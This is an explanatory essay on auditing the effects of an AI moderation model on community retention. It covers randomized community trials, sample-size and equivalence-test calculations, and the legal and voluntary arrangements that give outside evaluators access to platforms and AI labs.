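A design that reveals an influence hidden by feedback can still miss one that spreads between users. An auditor should therefore work out what might be hiding an effect before choosing a design.

Suppose a company runs 600 separate communities of 200 members each. Half the members are newcomers and half are veterans, and about 50% of each group still post three months later. Each community has its own copy of the moderation model, which holds visible abuse at 8 posts per thousand. An auditor suspects that the level of moderation affects who stays, and the company agrees to an experiment. The auditor could proceed in six steps:

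1. **Name the suspected influence and what could be hiding it.** The model holds visible abuse steady, so the records contain few periods with more or less of it. Newcomers and veterans may react in opposite ways. A removed post also disappears for every reader, so members of the same community all experience the same moderation.
2. **Choose what to perturb.** If the auditor posted extra abuse, the model would remove more and cancel most of the change. The auditor instead raises the model's target from 8 to 12, and the model's own corrections then bring visible abuse to the new level. This measures the effect of a more lenient target. To measure the effect of having a model at all, the auditor would have to switch it off in some communities.
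3. **Choose the unit to randomize.** Whole communities get the new target or keep the old one by lottery.
4. **Measure effect modifiers and compensating actions as well as the outcome.** Before the lottery, the auditor records how long each member has belonged and asks what they think of removals. During the trial, the auditor logs arriving abuse, the model's removals and the human moderators' removals. If human moderators delete the extra abuse, readers never see it, and unchanged retention says nothing about how they would have reacted.
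5. **Fix the analysis in advance.** The plan states the outcome, the date of measurement, the groups, the test and the largest effect that would count as negligible. An analyst who tests ten independent groups at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when there is no effect.
6. **Report a null result as a bound on the effect.** The report gives the range of effects that the data leave open.

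Suppose 244 communities get the higher target and 244 keep the old one. Visible abuse rises to 12 in the first group, which confirms that the change reached readers. After three months, retention there is 6 percentage points lower among newcomers and 6.6 points higher among veterans, each with a standard error of about 0.8. The average effect is 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.7. Without the membership records, the auditor would have seen only this average and detected no effect on retention. The separate estimates for newcomers and veterans imply that the higher target changed the outcomes of at least 6% of members.

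### Matching the design to the cause

| What hides the influence | Design that reveals it | Access it needs | Remaining blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disturb the steady variable and record what changes to oppose the disturbance, then repeat with the model frozen | Live changes, and logs of the model's actions | Conditions outside the tested range, and people who change their habits during the freeze |
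| Cancelling effects | Randomize, then compare groups chosen beforehand and, for numerical outcomes, whole distributions | Live changes, and records about each user | Groups that nobody recorded |
| Exclusive-or | Randomize both variables and compare all four combinations | Live control of both settings | A second variable that nobody thought of |
| Interference | Randomize whole communities, or vary the share of users treated | Live changes across whole communities | Contact between communities, and effects on the whole platform |
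| Lasting effects | Switch the model on in communities that have never had it, and follow them for months | Control over who gets the model first, and long-term records | Effects slower than the trial, and influence on people who already had the model |
| Slow sampling | Take several readings within the model's response time, and make a sudden change at a known moment | Detailed logs with time stamps, and live changes | Responses faster than the log |

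Randomizing two variables at once doesn't always require more people. Suppose the strict filter raises departures by 2 points among users without a notice about the removal policy and lowers them by 2 points among users with one. The two effects differ by 4 points, and the standard error of that difference is twice that of a two-arm comparison with the same total number of people. The experiment therefore has the same power to detect this difference as a two-arm experiment has to detect an effect of 2 points.

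To avoid sampling too slowly, the auditor needs a rough idea of how fast the model reacts. If the model finishes most of a correction within three hours, daily readings would miss it, but readings every 15 minutes would give about 12 data points over those three hours.

### How many communities the experiment needs

An experiment that randomizes individuals needs about 9,800 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 52%. Randomizing communities takes more, because members of the same community tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional member provides less new information. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this similarity as the share of the outcome's total variance that lies between communities. With m members in each, the required number of people grows by a factor called the design effect:

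1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98

Each arm then needs 9,800 × 4.98, or about 48,800 people, which is 244 communities. At 50% retention, even a correlation of 0.02 means that the communities' underlying rates have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points.

Larger communities would help little, because the differences between communities would remain. Even with unlimited members in each, the experiment would need 196 communities per arm, down from 244. Adjusting for each community's earlier retention rate would help more. If that rate explains three-quarters of the variance between communities, the adjustment reduces the requirement to about 97 per arm.

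An analyst who ignores the grouping and treats the 48,800 people as independent will calculate a standard error less than half its true size. A test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate would then have a rate of 38%.

The number of communities is often fixed, so the auditor has to calculate the smallest detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the experiment has a given chance of detecting, usually 80%. It is about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 come from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the required 80% chance. With 20 communities per arm and 200 people in each community, the standard error is 2.5 points and the smallest detectable effect is about 7 points. The company should know this before the trial begins, because a null result from these 40 communities would be compatible with a serious effect on retention.

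### What a null result allows an auditor to claim

In the imagined trial, the average effect was 0.3 points with a standard error of 0.7. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to 1.7, so the data are compatible with no average effect but also with a gain of 1.7 points. If auditors report only "We found no significant effect," readers won't see that range and may conclude that there was no effect.

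An equivalence test lets the auditor claim that an effect is small. The auditor first sets a margin Δ, the size below which an effect would not matter. The null hypothesis is that the effect is at least that large:

H₀: effect ≤ −Δ or effect ≥ Δ

The auditor then runs two one-sided tests, one against each limit, and claims equivalence only if both are significant. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and Δ. Here that interval runs from −0.9 to 1.5, so the auditor can claim equivalence with a margin of 2 points but not with a margin of 1.

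The choice of margin matters a great deal, and it can't be derived from statistics. Among the company's 120,000 members, an effect of 2 points amounts to 2,400 people. A company that chose the margin after seeing the data could make almost any result pass. Narrower margins also require more communities. If the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires about 267 communities per arm with a margin of 2 points and about 1,066 with a margin of 1 point, which is more than the company has.

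Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare a null hypothesis to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. In an ordinary test the presumption is that the model has no effect, so a small or careless audit favours the operator. In an equivalence test the presumption is that the effect is larger than a chosen margin, and an imprecise estimate cannot overturn it. An equivalence test therefore seems more suitable when an operator wants to claim that a model is harmless.

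Audit rules can leave design choices open. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to Cen and Alur, the city's rules require enough historical data to be "statistically significant" but don't make clear what that means. The required figures are aggregates, such as selection rates and median scores. The rules also forbid auditors to infer a candidate's missing race or sex, so the analysis of each group leaves out everyone who did not report that information.

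An equivalence test on the average would have passed the higher target at a margin of 2 points, even though newcomers' retention fell by 6 points. The auditor should therefore test each recorded group as well. To claim that every group passes, the auditor doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because a single failure rules out the claim, but each group must be large enough for a precise estimate. Opposite effects within a group can still cancel, so the report should also give bounds on the share of people whose outcomes changed.

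### Queries, logs and live changes

An auditor who can query the moderation model can submit any post and see the decision. Let h be the rule that turns a post into a decision, and let g describe how a community responds to the decisions. Queries reveal h, but the model's influence on the community also depends on g. For example, strict moderation could drive members away from one community and make no difference in another that uses an identical model. Every query would return the same answer in both, so the auditor could not distinguish the two communities by querying the model.

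Logs contain some information about g because they record what people did after the model's decisions. If the model always made the same decision in the same circumstances, the logs contain no other decision to compare it with, but the auditor can create that comparison by changing the live system.

Cen and Alur nevertheless argue that every auditor should at least have black-box access, which means being able to query the trained model without seeing its internals. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure and the "skeleton", which is the model's architecture without its learned weights. Each of these can lead to many different models, so none of them establishes how the finished system behaves. Queries give direct evidence about that system, expose fewer trade secrets, and let the auditor try situations that have not arisen yet. The auditor can also repeat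 the same test with little effort after an update, even one that changes the architecture.

This is a good case for black-box access as a minimum, but Cen and Alur say such access is not always sufficient. The blind spots they list mostly concern developers, such as their intentions and whether they follow good practices. For hidden influence, the larger blind spot is how users respond. In their Facebook example, the ranking formula around 2017 gave emotional "reactions" five times the weight of "likes", which amplified emotional content. Queries could have shown that the algorithm ranked such posts higher, but not whether people then wrote more of them.

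Black-box results for current language models may not match how the models would behave in practice, although Cen and Alur also claim that a match is guaranteed. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative about other settings.

Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) covers more of the path between a model and its real-world effects. Apollo, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, starts from those effects and works backwards through their causes. The nearest cause is the system's behaviour. Behind that are its "available affordances" (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world), then its capabilities, its training and the institutions that govern its developer.

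Affordances are useful for planning an audit. If the company let the moderation model suspend accounts as well as remove posts, the model's weights and its score for any post would stay the same, but it could affect the community in a new way. Apollo Research recommends auditing any proposed change to a system's affordances. The company could combine that audit with an experiment by first giving the model the new power in a random set of communities.

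Apollo Research's framework includes audits of the system itself, security, deployment, training design and governance. These audits give assurances about the causes of an effect, but none of them measures the effect on people. The framework's causal chain also has no link from the effects back to the model's inputs, so an auditor of a moderation model would have to add that feedback loop.

### Who may run such a test

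Under the EU's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can request data from very large platforms and search engines. RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026) reports that this right took effect on 29 October 2025 and covers research on systemic risks, including harm to mental health and risks to minors. HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from Croatia's regulator, adds that researchers get only the access that is necessary and proportionate for that research. The system is still new, and the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting to help launch the first requests. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) finds that significant legal, technical and organizational barriers remain.

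This right gives researchers access to data but does not entitle them to make a platform change what users see. However, the recitals of the Commission's detailed rules mention the results of A/B tests among the data that researchers can request. A researcher who obtained the individual records of such a test could look for opposite effects that cancelled out in the platform's averages. The Act also requires an independent audit of these platforms every year. The Commission's rules for those audits let auditors use experiments, but do not explicitly let them randomize what live users see.

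The EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models itself or through independent experts. Article 92 lets it request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. With this access, the Commission can query and inspect the model, but it cannot run experiments on the people who use it. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but only to remedy a problem.

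AI companies have made voluntary promises too. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. By mid-October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had such access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data remain off limits. That would make it hard to study what happens to users after different outputs.

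Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the programme is much narrower than Altman promised, with no access to internal Slack messages and limits on which employees assessors can talk to. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR run experiments on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. These experiments intervene on the model, but none of the quoted terms lets an assessor change what users receive.

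Evaluators may also be unable to publish their results. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that some existing contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a company treated the number of users or the size of a change as confidential, an evaluator could not publish a meaningful bound. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes writing both auditing and embedded evaluators into law. Such a law could settle who controls publication and whether evaluators may ask for live changes.

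For now, an outside auditor needs the operator's cooperation to change a live system, unless a browser extension can make the change. The auditor can still protect the result's credibility by drawing the lottery, filing the analysis plan, and getting the operator's data on every community in the lottery, including any that dropped out. The operator's engineers make the changes. The operator should also supply a dated list of all other changes to the system, because these can alter the comparison feed in the middle of a trial, as Meta's emergency measures did in 2020.

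### Consent and harm

Raising the target for visible abuse exposes members to more abuse. If each member reads 50 posts a day for 90 days, an extra 4 abusive posts per thousand comes to 18 per person, or nearly 880,000 views across 244 communities. The auditor could instead lower the target from 8 to 4 per thousand. Members would see less abuse, but the model would remove more harmless posts, and the result might not show what a more lenient model would do.

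Researchers can ask individuals for consent when the treatment affects only their own feed, as they did in the Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020. Facebook did not ask for consent in 2012, when it altered the emotional content of about 689,000 users' feeds for a week. The journal that published the results in 2014 later added a statement of concern about consent. Volunteers may react differently from other users, which is a reason to limit the conclusions to people like them.

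Individual consent is harder to arrange when the auditor randomizes communities, because a member who refuses still reads the same forum as everyone else. The company could ask each community's representatives for permission, tell all members that moderation may vary during the trial, and offer a personal filter to anyone who wants less abuse. Giving both arms the same notice prevents the notice itself from creating a difference between them. Members who turn on the filter should stay in their original arm for the analysis, because excluding them would remove the people most bothered by the change.

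The AI Act as adopted in 2024 generally requires companies that test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before release to obtain informed consent and ensure that decisions can be reversed. But reversing a decision may not reverse its effect. For example, the user who wrote a removed post may have left the platform for good before a moderator restores it.

Some of these objections are weaker if the company is going to raise the target anyway. Starting with randomly chosen communities exposes fewer people at first than changing every community at once, and the company can cancel the rest of the rollout if members suffer. This argument does not justify a change made only for the experiment, and the company still has to ask whether the change is acceptable at all.

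The plan should also include a rule for stopping early. The auditor might check newcomers' departures after six weeks and end the trial if departures in the arm that sees more abuse exceed those in the other arm by three standard errors. A single check with such a strict threshold adds little to the risk of a false alarm. The size of the trial also matters ethically, because with 20 communities per arm, 4,000 people would see more abuse in an experiment that would probably miss any effect smaller than about 5 points.
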